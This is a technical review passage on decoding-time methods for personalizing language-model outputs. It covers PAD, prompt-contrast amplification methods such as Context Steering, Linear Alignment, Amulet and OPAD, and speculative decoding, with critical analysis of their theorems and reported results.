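Here $\sigma$ is the function that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a difference in reward into a probability, and each token's probability is conditional on the text before it. Chen and colleagues first hold $w_p$ fixed and train the body of the model so that it learns general features. They then freeze the body and train only a small output layer that turns a preference into $w_p$. They use LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights, and make three passes over the data on four H100 GPUs.

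| Source | Size | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 160,000 | helpful, harmless, humorous, and combinations |
| HelpSteer2 | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| SafeRLHF | 30,000 | harmless |

The largest part of the data contains no new human judgments. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took an existing set of 160,000 prompts with answers and scored the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with three publicly available reward models. Chen and colleagues scored the same collection in the same way and paired answers whose scores differed by 0.5 to 1.5.

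*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings from about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts on five attributes. To get a clean, general-purpose dataset, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters disagreed too much on helpfulness, and they discarded roughly half of all annotations overall. This filtering makes sense for a general reward model but is less suitable for a personal one, since some of the discarded disagreement may have reflected differences in taste. Raters also agreed less on verbosity and complexity, which bear on style, than on helpfulness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.55 for verbosity, 0.43 for complexity and 0.79 for helpfulness.

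So PAD's reward model learned named qualities rather than any individual's choices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate preferences with explicit prompts, whereas real users often don't state theirs.

The training prompts also state the preference in words before the request. The body of the reward model therefore receives this description as input when it computes the features, although in the formula the preference acts only through $w_p$. Much of PAD's adaptation may come from the description. If so, PAD is more like a reward model with a preference prompt than the formula suggests. That would also avoid the problem with the length of the list, but it would remove the assumption that the theory of successor features depends on.

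PAD is therefore "training-free" only in the loose sense that the base model's weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues also apply the label to MetaAligner, which uses a separately trained model to rewrite finished answers.

### What the theorem promises for a new preference

Suppose the optimal forecasts for $n$ preferences are known, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and a new user arrives with weights $w_{n+1}$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes the token with the highest forecast under any of the known preferences. Chen and colleagues' theorem limits how far this policy falls short of the best one for the new user:

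$$Q^*_{n+1}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{n+1}(s,a) \;\le\; H\, \phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w_{n+1} - w_j \rVert$$

Here $H$ is the maximum number of tokens, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of any feature list, and the last factor is the distance from the new preference to the nearest known one. Chen and colleagues infer that PAD should do well on a new preference if it has already handled a similar one.

If we scale the features so that $\phi_{\max}$ is 1 and give every list of weights a length of 1, each token's reward lies between −1 and 1. A 500-token answer then earns between −500 and 500, so no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 1,000.

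| New preference | Distance to nearest known one | Shortfall allowed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of a known one | 0.1 | 50 |
| Unrelated (weights at a right angle) | 1.41 | 707 |
| Opposite | 2 | 1,000 |

The guarantee usefully limits the damage when the preference is a near-copy. It allows most of the possible damage when the preference is unrelated, and all of it when the preference is opposite.

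Even these figures are too favourable. The theorem adapts a result of Barreto and colleagues, whose bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of $H$, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the forecasts. Chen and colleagues' version has neither the 2 nor the $\epsilon$.

The factor of 2 is needed because the old weights can cause two errors: they can underrate the policy that the new user would like best, and they can overrate the policy they select. Chen and colleagues' proof scores the old policy by the old preference, so it counts only the first error. A one-token answer gives a counterexample to their bound. Suppose a single feature is +1 for one token and −1 for the other, with a known weight of −0.01 and a new weight of 1. The old policy chooses the second token,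 so the new user loses 2, but the theorem allows a loss of only 1.01. With the factor of 2 restored, every shortfall in the table doubles, and the bound already guarantees nothing at a distance of 1.

Dropping $\epsilon$ amounts to assuming perfect forecasts, and the trained helpers in Controlled Decoding fell well short of that.

The theorem also takes $w_{n+1}$ as given. In PAD, the output layer has to produce those weights from a description that may not have appeared in training, and nothing bounds its error. PAD's decoding procedure also uses the scores of only one model, whereas the policy $\pi$ compares stored forecasts for several preferences.

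The most basic assumption is that the existing features can express the new preference. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others. But its features included the distances to all twelve targets, so each new goal already had its own feature. A reward model may have no such feature for a user who wants answers in the style of a sea shanty.

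### Results on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

Chen and colleagues tested PAD on a held-out part of HelpSteer2 and on P-Soups, a set of 50 open-ended prompts from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Jang, Kim and colleagues picked the P-Soups prompts by hand and edited out any request for a particular style. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had been trained on example answers but not on human preferences.

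The table gives each method's average rewards on P-Soups and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base model's. MORLHF is RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards. "Rewarded soups" and the "personalized soups" of Jang and colleagues both average the weights of separately tuned models.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | – |
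| MORLHF | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 33% |
| Rewarded soups | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 59% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.08 | 62% |
| MOD | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Personalized soups | −0.72 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 81% |
| PAD, all three qualities at once | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 78% |
| PAD, one quality at a time | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 84% |

The paper's headline figure, the 84% in the last row, combines three separate runs, each steered toward one quality and graded on that quality. The row above shows the results for a user who wants answers that are helpful, harmless and funny at the same time. There, PAD's win rate is 78%, below the 81% of personalized soups and only just above the 76% of a plain preference prompt, although PAD's reward scores are higher than those of personalized soups on all three qualities.

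When PAD steered for all three qualities, nearly all of its improvement over the base model was in humour. The humour score rose by 1.68 and harmlessness by 0.02, while helpfulness fell by 0.10. On HelpSteer2, the same setting lowered helpfulness from 0.56 to 0.36, and PAD's win rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was only 43%. Steering for one quality at a time did better on HelpSteer2 too, with an average win rate of 80%.

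The reward scores are also partly circular. The helpfulness, harmlessness and humour models that scored the answers are the same kind of model that labelled the 160,000 training examples. PAD's reward model learned to reproduce those labels, so high scores are to be expected. Most of the trained methods PAD was compared with had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair, but the base model did not. On ArmoRM, a different reward model, PAD and the base model scored about the same. When PAD steered for all three qualities, it scored 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness, compared with 0.63 and 0.97 for the base model. ArmoRM did not score humour.

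GPT-4 is therefore the only outside check on humour, where it preferred PAD's answers 83% of the time when the preference included all three qualities. With 50 prompts, the standard error on a win rate for one quality is about six points, so sampling error could plausibly explain PAD's lead over MOD but not its lead over the untouched base model.

One of the printed examples shows that an answer can win without meeting all of the user's preferences. The user asked what self-sufficient living spaces need and wanted the answer to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The prompted base model took the instruction literally and wrote about "humor principles". PAD gave a sensible account of water, energy, waste and a vegetable garden, but included no jokes. GPT-4 chose PAD's answer, citing its practicality without mentioning humour.

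A single preference can still visibly change the output. Chen and colleagues had PAD write an internship offer from Apple in several styles. The "humorous" version described an internship at One Infinite Loop, where coffee flows "like a never-ending fountain". The "verbose" version added clauses on travel, confidentiality and intellectual property until it hit the length limit mid-sentence.

### "Expert", "informative" and "creative"

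To test preferences outside the training data, Chen and colleagues defined three more dimensions: expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. Choosing one option from each gives eight combinations. For all eight, PAD beat the base model on the P-Soups prompts more often than preference prompting or MetaAligner did.

Several of these supposedly unseen preferences resemble qualities in the training data. HelpSteer2 supplied ratings for complexity, which is close to "expert", for verbosity, which is close to "informative", and for correctness, which is related to "factual". The sample training prompt that Chen and colleagues print even has "expert and comprehensive" as its stated preference, though that may be only an illustration. "Creative" has no direct counterpart in the data, though the examples of humour may have helped with it. The test is good evidence that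 PAD handles new wordings and new combinations of familiar qualities, which are small distances in the theorem's terms. It did not include preferences at a large distance, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The printed answers add to the doubt. For the preference "expert, informative, and creative", the question was whether a boy and a girl can be just best friends. PAD and the prompted model both wrote a paragraph about mutual respect and boundaries. GPT-4 judged PAD slightly better for its depth but described its answer as "sticking to conventional wisdom", so it found little effect on creativity, the one quality that was really new.

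Another user wanted "preliminary, concise, and factual" advice on visiting Okinawa. Both methods produced five-item lists of more than 150 words. PAD's began with thanks "for considering my recommendation" and ended with wishes for a pleasant visit. GPT-4 rated the two lists equally concise and preferred PAD's for its extra detail, nearly the opposite of what the user had asked for. Chen and colleagues' sample judging prompt may explain this, because it lists harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail as the qualities to rate and doesn't include the user's preference. If GPT-4 worked from similar instructions throughout, it was rewarding detail even in the four combinations that included "concise".

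### Other base models and other settings

Since PAD doesn't change the base model, the same reward model can steer other base models. Chen and colleagues tested it on four more without retraining the reward model.

| Base model | Average reward before | Average reward with PAD | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.96 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on example answers | 0.53 | 1.20 | 75% |
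| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 0.97 | 0.96 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.21 | 1.45 | 85% |

This is PAD's most useful practical result, because tuning the language model itself would have to be repeated for each of the four models. The models do not all divide text into the same tokens, so a reward model that scores one vocabulary needs some conversion for another. The gain depends heavily on the model's starting score. Mistral's humour score rose from −0.95 to 0.93. The chat version of Llama 2 fell from 1.38 to 1.08, yet GPT-4 judged its answers with PAD funnier 56% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite such conflicts as a sign that the reward models are sometimes unreliable.

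The standard setting gives the reward a weight of 1. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 1.5, reward scores rose at first, but past a certain point helpfulness and harmlessness fell. They suspect that strong steering pulls the answers too far from the base model's knowledge. The number of candidate tokens mattered much less. Going from 5 candidates to 100 made the wording slightly more varied but hardly changed how well the answers fit the preference, presumably because a moderate reward can't make up for the low probability of tokens far down the list.

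Chen and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of ten complete answers instead of steering token by token. This gave a slightly higher harmlessness score than steering did, 1.09 against 1.03. Humour barely improved, from −0.92 for the base model to −0.78, while steering raised it to 0.82. Steering took about twice as long per answer as the base model. Humour is evidently one of the styles this base model produces too rarely for best-of-$n$ to find.

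## Amplifying the effect of a preference prompt

PAD needed about 225,000 training examples to score tokens. A preference prompt needs none, but its effect is often weak. In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) told a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model "I got a D- in elementary school science" and asked it to explain Newton's second law. The model gave a textbook definition and an example with a force of 10 newtons. When they amplified the effect of the remark, the model told the user not to worry about the grade and broke the law down into parts.

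The amplification requires no training. The program runs the same model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

### Two runs of one model

At each step, let $\pi_c(a)$ be the probability that the base model gives token $a$ when the preference prompt $c$ comes before the request, and $\pi_0(a)$ the probability without the prompt. The log-ratio is

$$\ell(a) = \log \frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

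It is positive for tokens that the prompt makes more likely and negative for the others. The program multiplies it by a number $k$, the contrast strength, and adds the result to the token's unprompted score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_0(a) + k\,\ell(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a) \left(\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^{k}$$

At $k = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $k = 1$ the result is ordinary preference prompting. Above 1, the program goes further in the direction in which the prompt moved the model. Suppose the user is a toddler and the model is choosing the first word of its answer:

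| First word | No prompt ($k=0$) | Plain prompt ($k=1$) | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 60% | 40% | 21% | 3% |
| Sure | 30% | 35% | 31% | 12% |
| Wow | 10% | 25% | 48% | 85% |

With the prompt alone, "The" is still the most likely word. At a strength of 2, "Wow" becomes the most likely, and at 4 it is almost certain. The prompt slightly raises the probability of "Sure", but amplifying the prompt's effect then lowers it because "Wow" gains more.

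DeRa uses the same formula to compare a model before and after training on human feedback. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) names two earlier related methods. Contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one to suppress generic text, and classifier-free guidance compares prompted with unprompted text to make a model follow its prompt more closely. The method in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* compares the desired prompt with the default assistant prompt instead of with no prompt, so the subtraction also removes some of the default assistant style.

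### What the ratio measures

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why the log-ratio can stand in for a reward. Imagine a reader who knows that a text came from the base model but not whether the preference prompt was there. When the next token $a$ appears, the reader's odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid a)}{P(\text{no prompt} \mid a)} = \frac{P(\text{prompt})}{P(\text{no prompt})} \times \frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

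The ratio measures how strongly this token indicates that the prompt was there. If the reader starts at even odds, "Wow" in the table raises the probability that the prompt was there to 71%, and "The" lowers it to 40%. The ratios multiply over an answer, so ten tokens with a ratio of only 1.2 each would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

The log-ratio scores each token using what the model learned from its training text about how people write for toddlers or how a terse expert writes, so the model serves as its own reward model. Raising the ratio to the power $k$ counts the same evidence $k$ times. In terms of the RLHF solution, the log-ratio is the reward and $k$ is $1/\beta$, so a plain prompt corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

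However, the score measures how typical a token is of text written under the prompt, not how much the user would like it. He and colleagues point out that "I am of low STEM proficiency" also indicates that the topic is science, so it raises the probability of every science word. When they amplified "I am weak in STEM" and asked about Newton's second law, the model first explained what STEM stands for and recommended programming languages to learn. They address this by contrasting descriptions of low and high proficiency, so that the shared topic cancels out. Typical tokens can also reflect stereotypes, and *CoS*, an abstract for the same method, warns of associations such as "female" with "housekeeper".

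Amplification also has no effect when the model gives the same probabilities with and without the prompt, because every ratio is then 1, and so is every power of it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, list this as a limit of their method and give the example of a model that refuses to answer with or without the prompt. They add that amplification can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

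### Linear Alignment: a derivation from RLHF

In *Linear Alignment*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) derived the contrast by asking what RLHF would do to the model's output at a single step if it could change that output directly instead of through the weights. The goal is to choose logits $\mu$ that make the expected reward $Q(\mu)$ as high as possible without moving too far from the original logits $\mu_0$.

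Since $Q$ is a complicated function, they replace it with a straight-line approximation near the starting point:

$$Q(\mu) \approx Q(\mu_0) + (\mu - \mu_0) \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, a list that gives, for each logit, how fast the reward rises as that logit rises. They then limit how far the new output may diverge from the old one. In the simplest version they assume that acceptable outputs are spread around $\mu_0$ in a bell curve, which turns the limit into a maximum distance $R$. A linear function on a ball is highest at the edge, in the direction of the gradient, so the solution is a single step:

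$$\mu^* = \mu_0 + R\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

(The paper prints the fraction inside $R$ upside down, so that a looser limit would give a shorter step. This has no practical effect, because the researchers choose the step size by hand.)

Computing the gradient would normally require a reward model, but Gao and colleagues instead estimate it as the difference between the model's output with the preference prompt and its output without it. They reason that the gradient should favour outputs that are more probable under the wanted preference than under preferences in general, and they treat the unprompted model as the average over preferences. They call this estimate self-contrastive decoding. When the outputs are logits, their difference is the log-ratio of the two probabilities plus a constant, which the softmax removes.

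The derivation justifies moving along the gradient, but it assumes that the prompt's effect is the gradient of something the user values. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small steps, whereas the method worked best with a step size of about 3, well beyond the prompt's own effect. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that the gradient estimate becomes poor unless the preference prompt is subtle.

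To test the method on personal preferences, Gao and colleagues built a set of 536 examples, each pairing a question with a description of a user. They started from real questions and had GPT-4 generate more. The table gives each model's accuracy at matching the user's preference.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Linear Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.1% | 67.0% |
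| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| ChatGPT | 76.6% | – |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | – |

Mistral gained 11 points and matched the ChatGPT of the time. The two Llama chat models, which had been trained with RLHF, gained only 3 to 5 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that heavy training on general helpfulness and harmlessness had made them less responsive to individual users. If so, the preference prompt has a smaller effect on a heavily trained model, which leaves less for the log-ratio to amplify. Raising the step size from 3 to 8 did little harm to Mistral's results.

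### Context Steering: a dial for the user's context

He and colleagues do without the optimisation theory. They subtract the logits of the run without context, $h_0$, from those of the run with it, $h_c$, and add a multiple of the difference:

$$h = h_c + \lambda\,(h_c - h_0) = (1+\lambda)\,h_c - \lambda\,h_0$$

The contrast strength is therefore $1 + \lambda$. Another formula in the paper uses $\lambda$ as the whole exponent, so the same value gives a weaker effect there. The "context" can be a preference, such as a taste for comedies, or a fact about the user.

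The main experiment tested whether people could perceive the effect of changing the contrast strength. Fifteen participants each read 70 film descriptions, written for someone who likes a certain genre, at contrast strengths from 0 to 4. Many of the pairings were deliberately mismatched, such as *Blade Runner 2049* described for a comedy fan. Without knowing the strengths, participants rated how personalised each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with contrast strength (rank correlation 0.67).

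This evidence is unusually direct because people, rather than a model, did the judging. But they rated how personalised the texts were, not how useful or accurate they were. With the plain prompt, the model described *Blade Runner 2049* as thought-provoking and warned the comedy fan not to expect many laughs. At a strength of 4, it described "humorous exchanges between the Replicants" and campy comic relief in Jared Leto's performance. Someone who chose the film because of that description might be disappointed.

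On a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at a strength of 4, even when the context was irrelevant or false. At strengths of 5 and above, He and colleagues typically ran into numerical problems.

A negative strength doesn't produce the opposite preference. Reversing "I am weak in STEM" led the model to write a standard explanation of Newton's law rather than one for an expert. This happens because, under the formula, a negative strength favours whatever would be surprising in an answer to someone weak in science. That includes many kinds of text, such as text for people who are average at science or good at art.

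Several contexts can be combined by adding up their separate differences from the unprompted run:

$$h = h_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(h_i - h_0)$$

Here each $\lambda_i$ is a full contrast strength, so a value of 1 gives the plain effect of that context. A hungry, adventurous visitor to Tokyo got suggestions for unusual food. The sum worked less well when the contexts conflicted. For a user with a deadline who wanted both to stay late at work and to spend evenings with family, setting both strengths to 2 produced the phrase "spend time at evenings to endure families critical projects have deadlines". Tokens that suited one wish evidently alternated with tokens that suited the other.

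### Amulet: many rounds for every token

Zhang, Bai and colleagues consider a single step like Linear Alignment's too crude. Their method, Amulet, treats each token as a separate online learning problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly revises a choice based on the results so far. Amulet improves the policy over many rounds before choosing each token.

The first policy, $\pi_1$, is the model with the preference prompt. In round $i$, each token receives a utility in proportion to the current log-ratio:

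$$u_i(a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The next policy maximises the total utility from all rounds so far, less two penalties. One has weight $\lambda$, counts once per round, and charges for distance from the prompted model $\pi_1$. The other has weight $1/\eta$ and charges for distance from the latest policy $\pi_t$. Solving this by trial and error for every token would be slow, but the problem has an exact solution:

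$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \Big[\pi_t(a)\; \pi_1(a)^{\lambda\eta t}\; e^{\eta U_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(\lambda\eta t + 1)}, \qquad U_t(a) = u_1(a) + \dots + u_t(a)$$

This formula looks more elaborate than Context Steering's, but it does the same thing. Once we take logarithms, every term in it is a combination of $\log \pi_0$ and the log-ratio $\ell$. Suppose that the policy in each round $i$ so far is the contrast formula with some strength $k_i$. For the first round this is true, with $k_1 = 1$. The utility is then $\alpha k_i\,\ell(a)$ plus a constant, and putting this into the solution gives

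$$\log \pi_{t+1}(a) = \log \pi_0(a) + k_{t+1}\,\ell(a) + \text{constant}$$

$$k_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha\eta\,(k_1 + \dots + k_t) + \lambda\eta t + k_t}{\lambda\eta t + 1}$$

So the policy after any number of rounds is still the contrast formula, and the rounds only determine its strength. The strength depends on $\alpha$, $\lambda$, $\eta$ and the number of rounds, but on nothing about the prompt, the text or the token. With the paper's defaults, $\eta = 10$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 2$, it develops as follows:

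| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast strength | 1 | 1.95 | 2.46 | 2.80 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

Setting $k$ directly to 5.6 would give the same probabilities as running Amulet for 60 rounds. Context Steering would also give these probabilities with its $\lambda$ set to 4.6.

When $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$, as it does by default, each new strength is roughly one more than the average of all earlier ones, so the strength rises ever more slowly but never stops rising. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the policy converges at a linear rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. The proof requires $1 - \eta\lambda - \eta$ to lie between 0 and 1, but at the defaults it is −29. If $\alpha$ were smaller than $\lambda$, the strength would level off at $\lambda/(\lambda -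 \alpha)$, which is 2 for $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. At the defaults, the policy instead approaches one that always picks the token with the highest ratio, however improbable that token is.

The formula also accounts for what Zhang, Bai and colleagues saw when they varied the settings. Scores rose sharply between 0 and 20 rounds, where the strength goes from 1 to 4.5. Most runs did best with 40 to 80 rounds, and more rounds made the answers worse. They suspect overfitting to a utility that only approximates what the user wants, which is consistent with the strength growing as rounds are added. The sweep over rounds tested no strengths between 1 and 4.5, so it can't show whether a moderate strength would have done as well.

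A separate sweep over $\lambda$ reaches that range, but only for one model and one preference, "creative". Scores were best at $\lambda = 2$ and lower at smaller and larger values. If the runs used 60 rounds, the contrast strength was over 100 at $\lambda = 1$, 5.6 at $\lambda = 2$ and about 1.9 at $\lambda = 4$. The learning rate $\eta$ made little difference once it was large, and it nearly cancels in the formula. Amulet's four settings are therefore an indirect and rather sensitive way to set one number, the contrast strength.

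### Where Amulet won and where it didn't

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested Amulet in 64 settings, one for each combination of four base models, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). ArmoRM scored how well the answers followed instructions. Amulet had the best average score in 75% of the settings, Linear Alignment in 20%, beam search (which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones) in 3%, and the plain preference prompt in 2%.

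The table shows the average scores for the strongest and the weakest preference.

| Base model | Creative: prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Verbose: prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Settings Amulet won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 69% |
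| Qwen2 7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 56% |

Amulet's large gains were on Llama 3.1. Elsewhere, its scores usually differed from Linear Alignment's by only a few hundredths, and a count of wins doesn't show how small those differences were. On Qwen2, amplifying "verbose" gave a score of 0.30, slightly below the 0.31 that the model got without a preference prompt. For four further preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex), Amulet's share of wins fell to 57.8%, against 32.8% for Linear Alignment. Amulet did better when GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o preferred it to Linear Alignment even on Qwen2, 62% of the time on one set of questions.

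Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe Linear Alignment's update as working on logits. If that is right, this comparison is largely between two contrast strengths, and tuning Linear Alignment differently might close the gap.

"Verbose" may be a weak case because length is a property of the whole answer, and a single token gives little evidence about it. The model can, however, exaggerate its vocabulary at each token. Asked for verbose advice on travel scams, Llama 3.1 with Amulet addressed "peripatetic individuals" and called the task "incessant and unwavelmable", the last of which is not a word. This answer and those from the other methods all hit the length limit, so the test could hardly show the extra length that the user wanted.

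Some of the printed examples are clear successes for Amulet. In one, a user who wanted a concise answer asked for the most widely spoken language that is not an official language of the United States. With the plain prompt, the model named Mandarin, then retracted it and answered Hindi, while Amulet named Mandarin in one sentence. But when a user asked what happens if you give a man enough rope, Amulet replied that he could hang himself, "which is a serious and potentially life-threatening situation", whereas Linear Alignment at least treated the phrase as an idiom.

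### How strong is strong enough?

OPAD, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses the log-ratio as a reward and the prompted model as the reference:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_c(a)\left(\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The contrast strength is $1 + 1/\beta$. As written, the reward also includes the log-ratio of the previous token. That token is already fixed, so its log-ratio is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that including it raised the win rate against a plain prompt from 30% to 38% on Mistral. The formula can't produce that gain, so it must come from noise in the judging or from code that doesn't match the formula.

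OPAD's optimum is much lower than Amulet's. The researchers had a model answer as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet or a talk-show host, and counted OPAD's wins and losses at three strengths, apparently against the plain prompt:

| $\beta$ | Contrast strength | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

A strength of 3, which Amulet passes by its fifth round, already lost more often than it won. The difference in prompts probably explains part of this. Amulet's prompt is one short sentence, such as a request to be as concise as possible. OPAD's poet prompt describes a whole character, including a "meticulous observation of things around you", and Zhu and colleagues found that such prompts shift the probabilities further than general instructions do. The strength multiplies the shift the prompt causes, so a detailed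 prompt needs a lower strength. The judges also differed, and a reward model may penalize stilted prose less than a language model acting as judge would.

The benefit also shrinks as models get better at following prompts on their own. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, OPAD beat the plain prompt in 56% of role-playing comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 46.5% on the 13-billion version and 39.5% on the 33-billion. It lost 7.5% to 15.3% of comparisons, and the rest were ties. Zhu and colleagues conclude that OPAD suits mid-sized models, which are capable enough to satisfy the preference but follow the prompt imperfectly.

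Amplification can also leave users worse off than a plain prompt. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models four preferences at once and had GPT-4o rate how well the answers met each, from 1 to 5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 3.97 for the plain prompt, 4.03 for OPAD, 3.52 for Context Steering, 2.92 for Amulet and 3.36 with no preference prompt. Amulet had won every one of its 64-setting comparisons on this same model. OPAD scored higher than Context Steering, and Context Steering higher than Amulet, on all four models tested. If Luo and colleagues kept each method near its usual settings, the methods with stronger contrast scored lower.

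### One strength for a whole answer

All four methods apply the same strength to every token, although a preference matters much more for some tokens than for others. *SteerX* (2025) measured this by comparing each token's logit with and without a user's history in the prompt, and found a large difference for only a subset of the tokens in the users' writing.

The log-ratio helps somewhat here, since a token that the prompt doesn't affect has a ratio of 1, and its score stays the same at any strength. But very improbable tokens can have large ratios by accident. After "San Francis", for example, both runs give "co" a probability of nearly 1, so its score hardly changes. If some wrong token has a probability of 0.0001 without the prompt and 0.001 with it, its ratio is 10. At a strength of 1.5, its chance of being chosen is about 0.3%. At 4, it is as likely as "co", and at Amulet's 5.6 it is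 40 times as likely. Limiting the candidates, as ARGS and PAD do with the ten most likely tokens, would exclude most such tokens.

A more thorough answer is to let the strength vary. Two recent methods do this by editing the model's internal activations rather than its token probabilities. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction of the edit fixed and varies its size with the context, which worked better than a fixed size. In *DIAL* (2026), a small trained network decides at each token whether to intervene and by how much. It makes no change if the model's current state already satisfies the instruction, and otherwise makes the smallest change that would. These results support the objection to a fixed strength, but they don't show how to vary the strength without training. DIAL's network has 20.6 million trained parameters, on a 9-billion-parameter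 model.

MATO varies the steering without training anything. It keeps a running total of the log-ratio for each preference over the answer so far, and treats a low total as a sign that the answer has neglected that preference. If $w_i$ is the weight that the user gave to preference $i$ and $L_i$ is its total, the new weight is

$$w_i^* \propto w_i\, e^{-L_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how far the weights may drift from the user's own. Suppose a user wants an answer that is friendly and concise in equal measure. If the totals are 3 for friendliness and 1 for concision and $\tau$ is 2, the weights for the next token become 27% and 73%. This corrects the balance between preferences as the answer develops. The total amount of amplification is still fixed, because MATO then applies Amulet's update with the same number of rounds at every token.

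## Using the same model to propose and to judge tokens

The methods that amplify a preference prompt combine several runs of the model into one score per token. Persona-judge, by Zhang and colleagues, instead gives two copies of the base model different preferences and roles, without training either copy. One copy, the draft, proposes the next few tokens, and the program decides which to keep by comparing the draft's probabilities with those of the other copy, the judge. This procedure comes from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models, and the proof behind that technique also implies a limit on what Persona-judge can do.

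### Speculative decoding

A large model is slow because it has to run once for every token it writes. But it can compute probabilities for every position in an existing text in a single run. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this by pairing a large target model with a small, fast draft model. The draft model writes several tokens, and the target model then checks them all at once.

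Let $q(t)$ be the draft model's probability for token $t$ and $p(t)$ the target model's. The program draws a proposal from $q$ and keeps it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)$$

It therefore always keeps a token to which the target model gives at least as high a probability as the draft model does, and it rejects some of the others. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated:

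$$p'(t) = \frac{\max(0,\, p(t)-q(t))}{\sum_{t'} \max(0,\, p(t')-q(t'))}$$

If every proposal survives, the program draws one more token from the target model, whose run has already produced the probabilities for it.

Suppose there are three possible tokens:

| Token | Draft $q$ | Target $p$ | Chance of keeping it if proposed | Proposed and kept | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
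| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The program keeps its proposal 60% of the time. The other 40% is split equally between B and C, because the target's probability exceeds the draft's by 0.2 for each. The totals in the last column equal $p$ exactly.

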